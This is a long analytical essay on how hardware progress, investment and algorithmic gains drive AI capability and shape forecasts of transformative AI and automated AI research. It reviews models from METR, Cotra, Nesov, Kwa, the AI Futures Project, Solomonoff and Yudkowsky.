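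In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov found a smaller effect in 19 open-weight reasoning models. Ivanov fitted the models' index scores to their loss and release date. Among models with the same loss, scores rose 6.9 points a year, about half the 13.3-point trend for the best open models. Ivanov doesn't know whether this applies to closed models.

So a developer may get large gains without better pretraining. Those gains may still need more compute, because post-training and longer answers use it too.

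### Task length

The evaluator METR measures capability in a more concrete unit, the time a task takes a skilled human. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt more than a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then has an AI agent attempt each task six times and fits a curve to the agent's chance of success against the human time. The model's "50% time horizon" is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. GPT-5's is about 2 hours and 17 minutes. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the agent works, and agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete.

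METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time for the time horizon of 196.5 days over the full record since 2019, and 130.8 days since 2023. In the 2.9 years that training compute takes to grow a hundredfold, the time horizon would grow about 40-fold at the slower rate and 250-fold at the faster one. As with the index, better methods contributed to the trend, so extra compute explains only part of the growth.

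METR's figures for the newest models are uncertain. It warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* notes that Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 12 hours but doesn't take the number literally, because there are few very long tasks and people often guessed how long the tasks take humans instead of measuring it. The tasks are also tidier than most real work, and METR found that agents did worse on messier ones.

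Genewein and colleagues argue that AI progress will be slow if each equal step in capability takes exponentially more compute, and exponential if capability grows in proportion to compute. Current evidence fits either description, depending on how capability is measured. Across much the same models, progress looks linear on the Capabilities Index and exponential in task length.

### Chess and Felten's argument

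Chess provides a longer record of how extra computing improves performance. The usual measure of a player's strength is the Elo rating. As with the Capabilities Index, only differences matter, and a player rated 100 points above an opponent should score 64% of the points in their games. In a 2018 post on Princeton's CITP Blog, the computer scientist Ed Felten showed that chess programs' ratings had risen in nearly a straight line for more than thirty years, while hardware and algorithms both improved exponentially.

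Part of the reason is that the number of possible positions grows so fast. A typical position offers about 35 legal moves, so looking one move further ahead takes about 35 times the work. A program that examined every possibility could search only 1.3 moves deeper on a computer a hundred times faster. Genewein and colleagues observe that adding compute to naive search fails in almost every realistic domain, including chess, and that the breakthroughs came from searching more efficiently.

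Suppose that each doubling of hardware adds 50 Elo points to a program's rating. A hundredfold increase in hardware then adds about 330 points, and the new program should score 87% against the old one. That is a big improvement, but it doesn't make the program a hundred times better.

Felten used chess to question I. J. Good's claim that a machine better than humans at designing machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion. Suppose that designing machines is like chess, so that exponential growth in the designer's intelligence produces only linear growth in its performance as a designer. If I is machine intelligence and k is a constant, then

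dI/dt = k log I

and after a time T, intelligence has grown roughly in proportion to T log T. That is barely faster than a straight line. Felten admitted that nobody knows whether machine design works this way, but found it very plausible, and concluded that believers in an explosion have the burden of proof.

This is a good answer to "unquestionably". It is weaker as a forecast, because the result depends heavily on the units. Elo is a logarithmic scale on which every 100 points multiplies a player's odds by about 1.8, so a straight line in Elo is exponential growth in the odds. Felten's equation also assumes that a given amount of design skill adds a fixed amount to I in each period. Chip designers have historically achieved percentage gains instead. If log I determines the percentage rate of growth, the equation becomes

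dI/dt = k I log I

and log I itself grows exponentially, which makes I grow faster than any exponential. The same diminishing returns thus produce either a crawl or an explosion. The answer depends on how quickly further improvements get harder to find, and the chess record can't tell us that about machine design.

### Thinking for longer

A developer can also keep the same model and use more compute on each answer. DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 from its ordinary model V3, and R1 scores 6.6 points higher on Epoch AI's index. Part of that gain came from extra training, which taught the model to use the additional reasoning steps well.

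Further gains from longer thinking have been smaller. OpenAI sells "Pro" versions of some models, which spend more compute on each answer. The index scores differ as follows:

| Model | Standard | Pro | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 150.0 | 150.3 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 153.3 | 155.1 | 1.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 156.5 | 158.6 | 2.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 158.7 | 161.7 | 3.0 |

The largest gain equals about two and a half months of progress at the recent pace. The confidence intervals overlap within each pair, but the Pro version scored higher every time.

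Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress sped up around the time developers began using more inference compute, training more heavily by trial and error, and building models that write out their reasoning. One of its four measures, based on a test called WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. That test gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, which may have limited how much they could benefit from the new methods.

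Cheaper hardware makes long thinking affordable but not quick. At 250 tokens a second, a model writes 900,000 tokens in an hour. If it needs a hundred times as many and has to write them one after another, the user waits more than four days.

To avoid the wait, the operator can run many attempts at once and keep the best. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

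1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, it has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in a hundred attempts. But someone has to recognise the right answer, which is easy for a computer-checked proof and hard for a business plan. Some problems are also beyond the model. On tasks that take humans between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Repeated attempts help with the tasks that had mixed results. METR made only six attempts per task, so it can't say how many of the consistent failures GPT-5 would solve in a hundred.

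### A hundred copies

Running more copies is the simplest use of cheaper hardware. Genewein and colleagues note that extra copies don't make an individual model more intelligent, but that a large organisation of them might be far more capable collectively. For work that divides into separate jobs, such as answering customers or checking contracts, a hundred copies get a hundred times as much done.

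Research is harder to divide. METR excludes easily divided work from its measure of task length, so it counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem, so a hundred copies of an AI couldn't work on all the problems at once.

Researchers who work in parallel also duplicate each other's work, and spend time keeping up with it. Economists often describe this by assuming that N researchers make progress in proportion to

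N^λ

where λ is between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.75, a hundred times as many researchers make progress 32 times as fast. With λ = 0.5 the speedup is tenfold, and with λ = 0.25 it is about threefold. Loosemore and Goertzel's 100H, research at a hundred times the human pace, would follow from a hundred copies of a human-level AI only if λ were 1.

Nobody knows the right λ for copies of an AI. It could be lower than for humans, since identical copies tend to have the same ideas and make the same mistakes. But Genewein and colleagues point out that AIs can share what they learn far faster than people can, and their owners can copy one that has already mastered a subject instead of training a newcomer. In AI research, the copies would also need compute for their experiments.

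Even if λ is low, the extra compute could have a large effect, because human research effort grows slowly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* puts its growth at less than 5% a year, and even at 5%, a hundredfold increase would take 94 years. If cheaper hardware provided the same increase in fifteen years by running more AI researchers, science could speed up a lot despite the duplicated work, provided the AIs were good enough to do the research.

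### If the best models stop improving

Cheaper computing could have very large effects even if frontier models never became more capable. Genewein and colleagues call this possibility "Cognitive Industrialization". The cognitive work that today's best models can do, however expensive now, would become cheap, standardised and available from interchangeable suppliers, much as machines made cloth cheap.

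They assume that the compute cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year, through a combination of better hardware and more efficient algorithms. Their example is a job that costs $1 billion in compute today. The last column below applies only their figure for hardware, an improvement of 1.5 times a year:

| Years from now | Cost with both improvements | Cost with better hardware only |
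|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| 6 | About $250,000 | $88 million |
| 8 | About $15,000 | $39 million |
| 10 | Just under $1,000 | $17 million |

Most of the fall in cost comes from algorithms. With better hardware alone, only a large company or a government could afford the job after ten years. But a job that costs $10,000 today would cost about $170, which many small businesses could afford every week.

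The report's examples of work that could become cheap include translating a 500,000-line software project into another programming language in under two weeks, and finding and fixing nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system. If anyone could order such work for a few dollars, people would use it for projects that nobody would pay for now.

Genewein and colleagues give several reasons the actual savings could be smaller. Some tasks will still need humans, who would then become the bottleneck. More advanced models may need much more compute, and a large share of useful work may require those models. This is especially likely where people compete. A company defending its network can't rely on a cheap old model if the attackers use the newest one, and both sides will spend more as prices fall. Developers may also use much of the new compute for research or simulations instead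 of serving customers. They still consider some degree of industrialization highly plausible, even if their estimates are wrong by some orders of magnitude or the trends last only five more years. After five years at the assumed rate, the billion-dollar job would cost about $1 million.

The argument is convincing for work that today's models already do well and that someone can check cheaply. For such work, the time from the first expensive demonstration to routine use depends largely on how fast costs fall. If a task is beyond every current model, making those models cheaper will help only where more attempts, longer reasoning or better coordination among models can make up for what a single model lacks.

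## How much do forecasts of transformative AI depend on hardware progress?

To date AI that is more capable than today's, forecasters usually start from the growth of training compute, and most of that growth has come from bigger budgets. Epoch AI's figures for November 2026 show the training compute of frontier language models growing fivefold a year since 2020 and the cost of training growing 3.5-fold a year. Dividing one by the other gives

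5 / 3.5 ≈ 1.43

so a dollar has bought about 43% more training compute each year, close to the 49% for chips alone. Because the factors multiply, you compare them by their logarithms. Log 3.5 is 78% of log 5, so spending accounts for 78% of the growth and cheaper compute for 22%. Training compute has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020. On this split, bigger budgets contributed a factor of about 1,300 and cheaper compute a factor of about eight.

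The split between spending and better hardware is easy to get wrong because two different quantities both grow 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI's figure is for the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter, which already includes improvements in the chips. Genewein and colleagues use 2.5 for growth in investment, and multiply it by 1.5 for better hardware. Multiplying Epoch AI's figure by 1.5 would count the better chips twice. Dividing it by 1.49 to remove the improvement in chips leaves growth in spending of about 1.7-fold a year.

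The largest training runs are therefore growing faster than the world's supply of AI computing power, which they can do only by taking a larger share of it. There is still some room for this, as Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025. But a developer that starts with 10% of the supply and doubles its share every year would need all of it in a little over three years.

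### A target six orders of magnitude away

Suppose that transformative AI needs a million times the effective compute of today's best models. The number is only an illustration, since nobody knows the real distance. Using Genewein and colleagues' factors of 1.5 for hardware, 2.5 for investment and 3 for algorithms, the wait is

years = 6 / (log₁₀ 1.5 + log₁₀ 2.5 + log₁₀ 3)

Dropping a term shows what happens if that source of growth stops:

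| Sources of growth | Orders of magnitude per year | Years to the target |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware, investment and algorithms | 1.05 | 5.7 |
| Investment and algorithms | 0.88 | 6.9 |
| Hardware and algorithms | 0.65 | 9.2 |
| Algorithms only | 0.48 | 12.6 |

While investment keeps growing, losing all hardware progress delays the target by a little over a year. Once investment has levelled off, the same loss delays it by 3.4 years. Hardware supplies 17% of the growth in the first row and 27% in the third, where the other sources of growth are smaller and make up for less of the loss.

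A slowdown in hardware progress would delay transformative AI less than a complete halt would. If hardware price-performance grew by 30% a year instead of 50%, the delay would be about four months if investment kept growing and about a year if it didn't.

Investment probably can't grow for long enough to reach a distant target on its own. It would have to rise almost 190-fold to get there in 5.7 years, which would turn a $10 billion budget into $1.9 trillion. If investment instead grows for three more years and then stays flat, the target is 7.4 years away with hardware progress and 10.1 years away without it.

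The waits in the table are proportional to the number of orders of magnitude remaining, so a target three orders of magnitude away would halve them. All these estimates assume that algorithms keep improving threefold a year whatever happens to compute, which some forecasters doubt.

### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy tried to estimate the distance instead of assuming it. Cotra asked how much compute it would take to train transformative AI with the algorithms of 2020, and then when somebody would be able to afford it. As *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* explains, the answer to the first part combines six comparisons with biology, or "anchors":

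- The lifetime anchor uses the computation that a human brain performs during childhood.
- The evolution anchor uses the computation that evolution performed on the way from the first animals with neurons to humans.
- Three neural-network anchors start from a model that takes about as much compute to run as the brain, and estimate how much data it would need. They differ in how much compute goes into each piece of data.
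- The genome anchor assumes a model with about as many adjustable numbers as the human genome.

Cotra gave each anchor a weight and got a range from 10²⁴ to 10⁵⁰ FLOP. To estimate the date, she assumed that the price of computing would halve every two and a half years for fifty years, and used single best guesses for algorithms and spending. The median was about 2052.

The halving time was a compromise between the recent trend and the faster one before it. Prices had halved every three to four years between 2008 and 2018, but the earlier trend had lasted much longer, and Nvidia had just released a chip that was much better than its predecessor. The commenter on the draft thought the compromise was too optimistic. They expected prices to keep halving every three to four years or more slowly, and gave only a 20% chance to a lasting return to faster progress.

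From 2020 to 2052, compute prices would fall about 7,000-fold if they halved every 2.5 years, but only about 570-fold if they halved every 3.5 years, a shortfall of 1.1 orders of magnitude. Making up that shortfall would take about thirteen more years if only hardware were improving, but only about two if algorithms also improved threefold a year. The compute requirement is far more uncertain, spanning 26 orders of magnitude.

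The comment's more lasting objection is that Cotra used point estimates for prices, algorithms and spending, so the final distribution left out uncertainty about them. According to the comment, including that uncertainty would make the forecast wider and later. One reader replied that extra uncertainty also makes early dates more likely. The early dates have held up better. AI chips have since improved faster than either side expected, with a doubling time of 1.7 years. In 2022, Cotra moved her median earlier, to about 2040, mainly for reasons other than chip prices.

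Later models kept the brain-based requirement and added the effect of AI on AI research. According to the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, Tom Davidson's model also makes hardware progress depend on the labour, capital and compute that go into hardware research, whereas Cotra assumed a fixed trend. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, reports that Davidson's model originally gave 2040 for AGI. With newer data, it gives a date in the late 2020s or early 2030s, because compute and algorithms advanced faster than Davidson expected. That is roughly a decade earlier, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of cheaper chips from that of bigger budgets.

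### A 0.4% chance by 2043

The most pessimistic of the well-known forecasts gives hardware a much larger part. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, define transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at human cost or less. They list ten things that would have to go right by 2043, and estimate the probability of each on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened:

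| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Someone invents the algorithms | 60% |
| AGIs learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running an AGI costs less than $25 an hour | 16% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist | 60% |
| Production of chips and power expands massively | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% |
| Wars don't derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% |
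| Depressions don't derail progress | 95% |

The product of these probabilities is 0.4%. The lowest is for the step about the cost of running an AGI, which depends on hardware. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that the brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations per second and that computers in 2023 were about five orders of magnitude less cost-efficient. They expect hardware to gain at most about two orders of magnitude in fifteen years, which leaves a gap of at least about three unless an AGI needs much less computing than a brain. They think it 80% likely that an AGI's requirement is within four orders of magnitude of the brain's, in either direction.

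You can roughly reproduce their 16% by treating that uncertainty as a bell curve centred five orders of magnitude above 2023 hardware, with an 80% chance that the true value lies within four orders of magnitude of the centre. A hardware gain of two orders of magnitude then has a 17% chance of being enough. If price-performance grew by 49% a year for fifteen years, hardware would gain 2.6 orders of magnitude, which would raise the chance to 22%.

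The estimate of the brain's computation matters far more than the assumed hardware progress. Joe Carlsmith's figure of 10¹⁵ operations per second is more than five orders of magnitude lower than the paper's. Using his figure while keeping the hardware gain of two orders of magnitude raises the chance to about 79%. Most of the pessimism about cost therefore comes from the assumed computing requirement, not the assumed pace of chip progress.

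Even that change would raise the joint estimate only to about 2%, because the other nine probabilities still apply. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge that multiplying ten probabilities almost guarantees a low answer, but reply that all ten steps are necessary. Whether they are depends on the definition of transformative AI. An AI that automated most office work and scientific research would surely transform society without needing cheap robots first.

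### After spending levels off

The six-orders example suggests that hardware matters most after budgets stop growing. *Slowdown After 2028* (Nesov, 2025) estimates when that might happen by comparing the training systems of successive years. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 chips. By 2026, a single site in Abilene, Texas, was to have 400,000 to 500,000 much faster chips, with about 160 times the total computing power. That is growth of 3.55-fold a year. Better price-performance contributes a factor of about 1.4, and higher spending accounts for the rest.

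The Abilene system would cost $22–28 billion. At the same rate of increase, its successors would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Nesov finds $140 billion borderline plausible and $770 billion out of reach, unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then. If it hasn't, growth in compute would slow to the 1.4-fold a year that better hardware provides. Compute for the largest models would have grown about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028, and another 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050.

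In this scenario, the pace of hardware sets the date almost alone:

| Growth in price-performance | Years to repeat the 2,000-fold gain |
|---|---|
| 30% a year | 29 |
| 40% a year (Nesov's assumption) | 22.6 |
| 49% a year (Epoch AI's current estimate) | 19.1 |
| 58.5% a year (a hundredfold per decade) | 16.5 |

Modest growth in budgets would have a similar effect. If spending grew by 10% a year on top of Nesov's 40% for hardware, the wait would be under 18 years. Slower spending growth could also slow hardware progress, since chip sales pay for much of the research that improves chips.

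Nesov's forecast for compute in 2026 looks slightly low. The Abilene system would have been equivalent to about 1.1 million Nvidia H100 chips, while Epoch AI puts the largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, at 1.5 million. But no single known site is on course for Nesov's 2028 figure, a $140 billion system equivalent to 15 million H100s. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million by January 2028. This doesn't prove that growth will slow, because developers can spread a training run over several sites.

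The commercial condition is harder to judge. In 2025 Nesov thought training by trial and error might only draw out abilities that models already had from pretraining, in which case much would depend on further growth in pretraining. Natural text would also run short at about the time spending levelled off. Models have since done original research, including a proof about the equations of fluid flow that Genewein and colleagues cite. This makes the pessimistic case less likely, but we still don't know whether revenue will grow quickly enough to pay for a $770 billion machine.

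Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* expects a slowdown even if AI is profitable. Investors are unlikely to commit trillions of dollars at once. They prefer to increase spending tenfold and see what it earns before deciding on the next increase. Each step takes longer than the last. A company can rent a few thousand GPUs almost immediately, but buying tens of thousands takes about half a year. A large data centre takes one to three years to build, and a new leading-edge chip factory takes four or five. The article's best guess is that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to lead times. On the trend when the article was written, OpenAI would have had a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but longer lead times would delay it until around 2035.

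Better chips would make up for part of that delay in spending. If price-performance improves by 49% a year, a trillion dollars would buy about seven times as much computing in 2035 as in 2030. A company that wanted only the computing power of the 2030 cluster could buy it before 2035, for much less than a trillion dollars.

So far there is little sign of the slowdown. The computing power of new chips has kept growing 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a fourfold yearly increase in Anthropic's spending on compute. The article did say that developers could sustain the growth of training runs for another year or two by giving training a larger share of their compute. It also noted that some builders are much faster than average, such as xAI, which finished the first Colossus data centre in 122 days.

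### If algorithms depend on compute too

In the six-orders example, algorithms went on improving at the same rate after investment levelled off. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume the opposite. Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, and experiments need compute. They write the rate of improvement as

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

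where A is algorithmic efficiency, E is the compute that goes into experiments, β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find and λ measures the returns to more experiments. If E grows at a steady rate, A eventually settles at a growth rate of λ/β times that of E. Algorithmic progress then speeds up and slows down in proportion to compute.

The paper combines this with METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI agent completes with a 50% success rate. Both the horizon and OpenAI's research compute grew exponentially from 2018 or 2019 to 2025. Under the paper's assumptions, the two growth rates must be proportional, so if compute growth halves, horizon growth halves too.

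To check this, the paper compares models within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but not much in method. Horizons rose with compute at a similar rate in both, and a single slope explained 91% of the variation within the families. The gains shrank at the largest sizes, which the paper attributes partly to Meta training its bigger models on no more text than its small ones. This is only supporting evidence, because it covers just two families and most of the horizons were inferred from other tests.

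The forecast uses OpenAI's own spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028, and assumes that price-performance improves at its 2018–2025 rate. Under these assumptions, AI that succeeds at one-month tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown.

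Hardware matters much more in this model than in the six-orders example. If spending is flat, compute grows only through better chips, so all progress depends on them. With Genewein and colleagues' factors, hardware supplies 31% of the growth in compute, so a time horizon that had doubled every 7 months would then double every 23 months. Reaching the target six orders of magnitude away would take 18.6 years after investment levelled off, rather than 9.2. If hardware also stopped improving, AI would never reach the target.

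The true effect is probably smaller. A commenter on Nesov's essay guessed that if all growth in compute and hiring stopped, the rate of algorithmic progress would take two or three years to halve, because researchers would learn to use what they had more efficiently. Recent data also fit the model poorly. The time horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, much faster than before, but the growth rate of training compute hasn't changed. Whitfill and colleagues also leave research labour out of their main model, so more or better AI researchers can't speed up progress in it. They acknowledge that this rules out a software intelligence explosion by assumption, and that the forecast would fail if one began.

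### Forecasts of automated AI research

Most recent models include AI labour, and their dates depend less on hardware. They usually forecast when AI research will be automated rather than when transformative AI will arrive, which might be soon afterwards or take longer.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by Thomas Kwa, has only eight parameters. Human researchers do the share of the work that AI can't, so as the automated fraction f rises, the same people get through 1/(1 − f) times as much. Software efficiency S then improves according to

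dS/dt = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

where L is human labour, C is compute, and α and ζ are the returns to each. The automated fraction follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute, C × S, increases, and it never quite reaches 100%.

Kwa assumes that growth in compute and human labour slows. Compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and twofold in 2030, and its growth rate then declines steadily to 1.25-fold a year by 2058. Human labour doubles every year until 2029 and then grows by 10% a year. Even so, the median date for automating 99% of AI research is late 2032.

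Kwa assumes that AI had automated between a quarter and a half of the work by January 2026. With the middle values for that share and for how quickly automation follows capability, reaching 99% automation takes about a two-million-fold increase in effective compute, or 6.3 orders of magnitude. The extremes of the ranges give about 3 and 10 orders of magnitude. A target of six is therefore not unreasonable, at least for this milestone.

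By late 2032, compute has grown by somewhat more than two of the required orders of magnitude, and software has to supply the other four. If price-performance improves by 49% a year, it contributes about 1.2 orders of magnitude, and most of the remaining growth in compute comes from higher spending. At the present pace of progress, a little over one order of magnitude a year, losing the entire price-performance contribution would delay the milestone by about a year. The delay would be longer if the loss also slowed research, and shorter if automation had already made progress much faster.

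In Kwa's sensitivity analysis, the predicted date depended most on how fast ideas get harder to find and how much extra capability it takes to automate more of the work. Changing the relative importance of labour and compute hardly affected the date, because both are growing quickly. METR's note concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress is deliberately slowed or "hits a wall". But its example of a wall combines slower growth in compute and labour from about 2030 with a failure to find new methods, so the conclusion depends partly on compute.

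The AI Futures Project's more detailed model shows the same pattern. Its December 2025 version forecast the full automation of coding about five years later than the group's previous model had. About one year of that difference came from slower projected growth in compute and the number of researchers, and about another came from counting compute for experiments as an input. The largest change, about two years, came from expecting less help from AI before coding is fully automated. In most of the simulations, software contributes most of the progress towards AGI.

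Since then the group's dates have moved a long way for reasons unrelated to chips. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo still expected slower growth in training compute and labour to hold back progress, before accounting for any help from AI. By April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead had moved Kokotajlo's median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 because AI agents had improved at coding faster than they expected (*Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) added two ways of estimating the compute that automated coding requires, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on AI companies' revenue, but left the compute projections unchanged from December.

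The biggest change came in November 2026, when *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a superhuman AI researcher, good enough to replace a company's whole human research staff, will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. Its main evidence was a METR estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as before, and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration is due to AI. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warned of possible errors, and METR's range for the speedup was 1.3 to 3 times. Kokotajlo's median for the same milestone had been 2031 in December 2025. It moved about four years earlier in eleven months, while chips improved at roughly their usual rate.

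If the milestone is that close, future hardware progress matters little, because the chips that will be used to reach it are already running or on order. With Genewein and colleagues' factors, a target twelve months away would be about fourteen months away without hardware progress. Chip prices matter much more to a forecaster who thinks that current methods will fall short and that AI will need several more orders of magnitude of compute after spending has levelled off.

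### Can hardware trends date AI at all?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the risks of advanced AI since the early 2000s, rejected forecasts like Cotra's altogether. He argued that an AI won't work the way a brain does, so we can infer little about how much computing power it will need from how much the brain has. The brain also runs on about 20 watts, he noted, but nobody could have predicted when AI would arrive by asking when engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts. He added that AI builders with better ideas need less compute, and that with the ideas of 2020, perhaps no realistic amount would be enough.

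Others raised the same objection to the neural-network anchors. A network the size of a brain might not have a brain's abilities if it is trained with current methods, and nobody can say how much compute their replacements will use.

Carl Shulman, who has worked on AI forecasting, replied that hardware is a good guide because it has changed so much more than anything else. Compute for AI has grown by many orders of magnitude, while human research effort has grown by only a few. Much software progress also consisted of finding methods that could use the new hardware. In Shulman's view, even a crude brain-based estimate is informative because it makes AI less likely at an insect's level of computing and rules out the most extreme compute requirements. It also implies that the chance of success is highest while compute is growing fast and falls if growth stalls.

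This reply is weak where it tries to divide credit between hardware and software, because the split depends on the goal. With modern software, winning the 1995 world computer chess championship would take about a fiftieth of the computing the winner used. Modern hardware would cut the cost of the winner's computing by far more than a thousandfold, so hardware looks more important for that goal. But no affordable amount of hardware would let 1995 software play at the level of 2015.

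Much of the argument was about whether Hans Moravec had been right. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec expected a $10 million supercomputer to match the brain's computing power before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer to do so by 2030. Yudkowsky took the earlier date as a failed prediction of human-level AI, and the AI Futures Project's review also reads it that way. Moravec's defenders point out that the date was for the hardware, and that the book has a section headed "Human equivalence in 40 years", which would mean about 2028. Shulman granted that Moravec had not foreseen the end of Dennard scaling and that AI was years behind the forecast, but noted that an enormous AI boom had begun at about the level of computing where Moravec said to expect one. The AI Futures Project's review still calls the record of brain-based forecasts "surprisingly good", noting that in about 2000 Ray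 Kurzweil and Shane Legg both predicted AGI in the late 2020s.

As of 2026, those dates look much better than they did when Yudkowsky and Shulman were arguing, but the reasoning behind them has held up less well. Moravec estimated in 1998 that matching the human brain would take 10¹⁴ operations per second. A computer running at that speed would perform about 10²³ operations in thirty years, roughly the time it takes to raise and educate a person. Nesov puts GPT-4's training compute at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or roughly 200 times as much, yet GPT-4 could not do most human jobs. Moravec did expect research to take far more computing than a single lifetime, but he did not expect developers to increase their training budgets more than threefold a year. The compute required was therefore higher than a simple comparison with the brain suggests, but the compute available also grew faster than chip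 prices alone would have allowed, so the two errors partly cancelled.

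## Could AI speed up hardware progress?

Most forecasts of transformative AI assume that chips keep improving at a pace set by human engineers. That assumption fails if AI takes over the engineers' work. Cheaper computing would then allow more AIs to do this work, which would make computing cheaper still. The first people to analyze this feedback loop concluded that progress would become infinitely fast within a few years.

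### Solomonoff's model

Ray Solomonoff, who had worked on machine learning since the 1950s, put the idea into equations. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, let c stand for the size of the computer science community, human and artificial together, with the human part counting as 1. Computing power per dollar is x, which also starts at 1. The model has two equations:

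dc/dt = R x

d(ln x)/dt = A c

In the first, R is annual spending on AI researchers. R = 1 means that a year's spending, at the starting price of computing, buys as much research capacity as the whole human community has. The second equation makes the percentage rate of improvement in computing proportional to the number of researchers. Solomonoff assumed that humans alone halved the cost of computing every four years, so A is (ln 2)/4, or about 0.17. Combining the two equations gives

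dc/dt = R + A(c² − 1)/2

Because the rate at which c increases rises with c squared, c reaches infinity at a finite date for any positive R. This takes about 4.5 years if R is 1, 11 years if R is 0.1 and 21 years if R is 0.01, so spending a hundredth as much makes the wait less than five times as long.

To estimate dates, Solomonoff guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost $10 million in 1985 and would cost a thousandth of that forty years later. Ten thousand such machines, enough to match the computer science community, would then cost $100 million in 2025. With $10 million a year spent from then on (R = 0.1), his equations reach infinity in about 2036. He took the infinity as a sign that the equations stop working near that date, but thought it very likely that the research community would grow at least a hundredfold in those eleven years.

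Nearly all of this growth comes at the end. With R = 0.1, the community takes 5.3 years to double, 9.8 years to grow tenfold and 10.9 years to grow a hundredfold. The last tenfold gain takes thirteen months, which leaves little time to manufacture the chips that it requires. (A faster trend in chips shortens the whole process. If computing became twice as cheap every 1.7 years, as it does now, the infinity would arrive after about six years.)

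Solomonoff thought the critical assumption was that costs would keep falling exponentially. They had done so only because engineers kept finding radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits, and he admitted that his confidence in future discoveries was only "a faith based on performance of the past". He added in an afterthought that he might have underestimated how much the machines would achieve. He expected a machine with n times the capacity to be much more than n times as productive, because the parts of one large machine can share all their information. Economists usually assume that n times as many researchers will be less than n times as productive.

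### The speed explosion

Eliezer Yudkowsky gave a simpler version of the argument in 1996. Suppose that computing speed doubles every two years of the designers' own time, and that the designers are human-level AIs running on the chips they design. The first doubling takes two years. The designers now think twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third takes six months, and so on:

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4

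Speed would pass every finite level within four years. This is a "speed explosion", because the designers get faster without getting any cleverer. It depends on several assumptions:

- AIs do all the work, so that nothing waits for a human.
- Their thinking speeds up in proportion to the chips.
- Each doubling takes the same amount of work as the last.
- Experiments and factories speed up as much as the thinking does.
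- Physical limits are still far away.

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, spelled out most of these assumptions and called the scenario "not the tiniest bit realistic". To make it work, he had to imagine a whole economy of human minds running as software on its own chips, including the engineers, the customers and the investors, with robots that got faster at the same rate. If y is the time that these people experience and t is calendar time, then

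dy/dt = e^y, so y = −ln(C − t)

which goes to infinity at the date C.

Yudkowsky used the example to distinguish this case from a much weaker kind of feedback. Chip engineers already use computers, and some people took that to mean that faster chips already speed up Moore's law. Yudkowsky asked what would happen if Intel's engineers had to use computers from ten years earlier, or received some from ten years later. He guessed that the doubling time would change from eighteen months to perhaps nineteen with the older computers or seventeen with the newer ones, because computers were not what held the engineers back. If the engineers themselves ran on the chips, chips six doublings ahead would make progress 64 times as fast.

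A commenter objected that designing a modern processor on 1998 hardware would be impossible, since engineers have to simulate a chip before making it. Yudkowsky replied that Intel would connect many old machines and pay a bit more, though he conceded that simulating the physics of new kinds of chip might be a problem. Neither had figures from inside Intel.

More usefully, he observed that we can't tell from past data whether chips improve with time or with the amount of research, because human engineers have always thought at the same speed. He preferred the second hypothesis because research causes the improvement. That seems right, but then we need to check the assumption that each doubling takes the same amount of research, which we can do.

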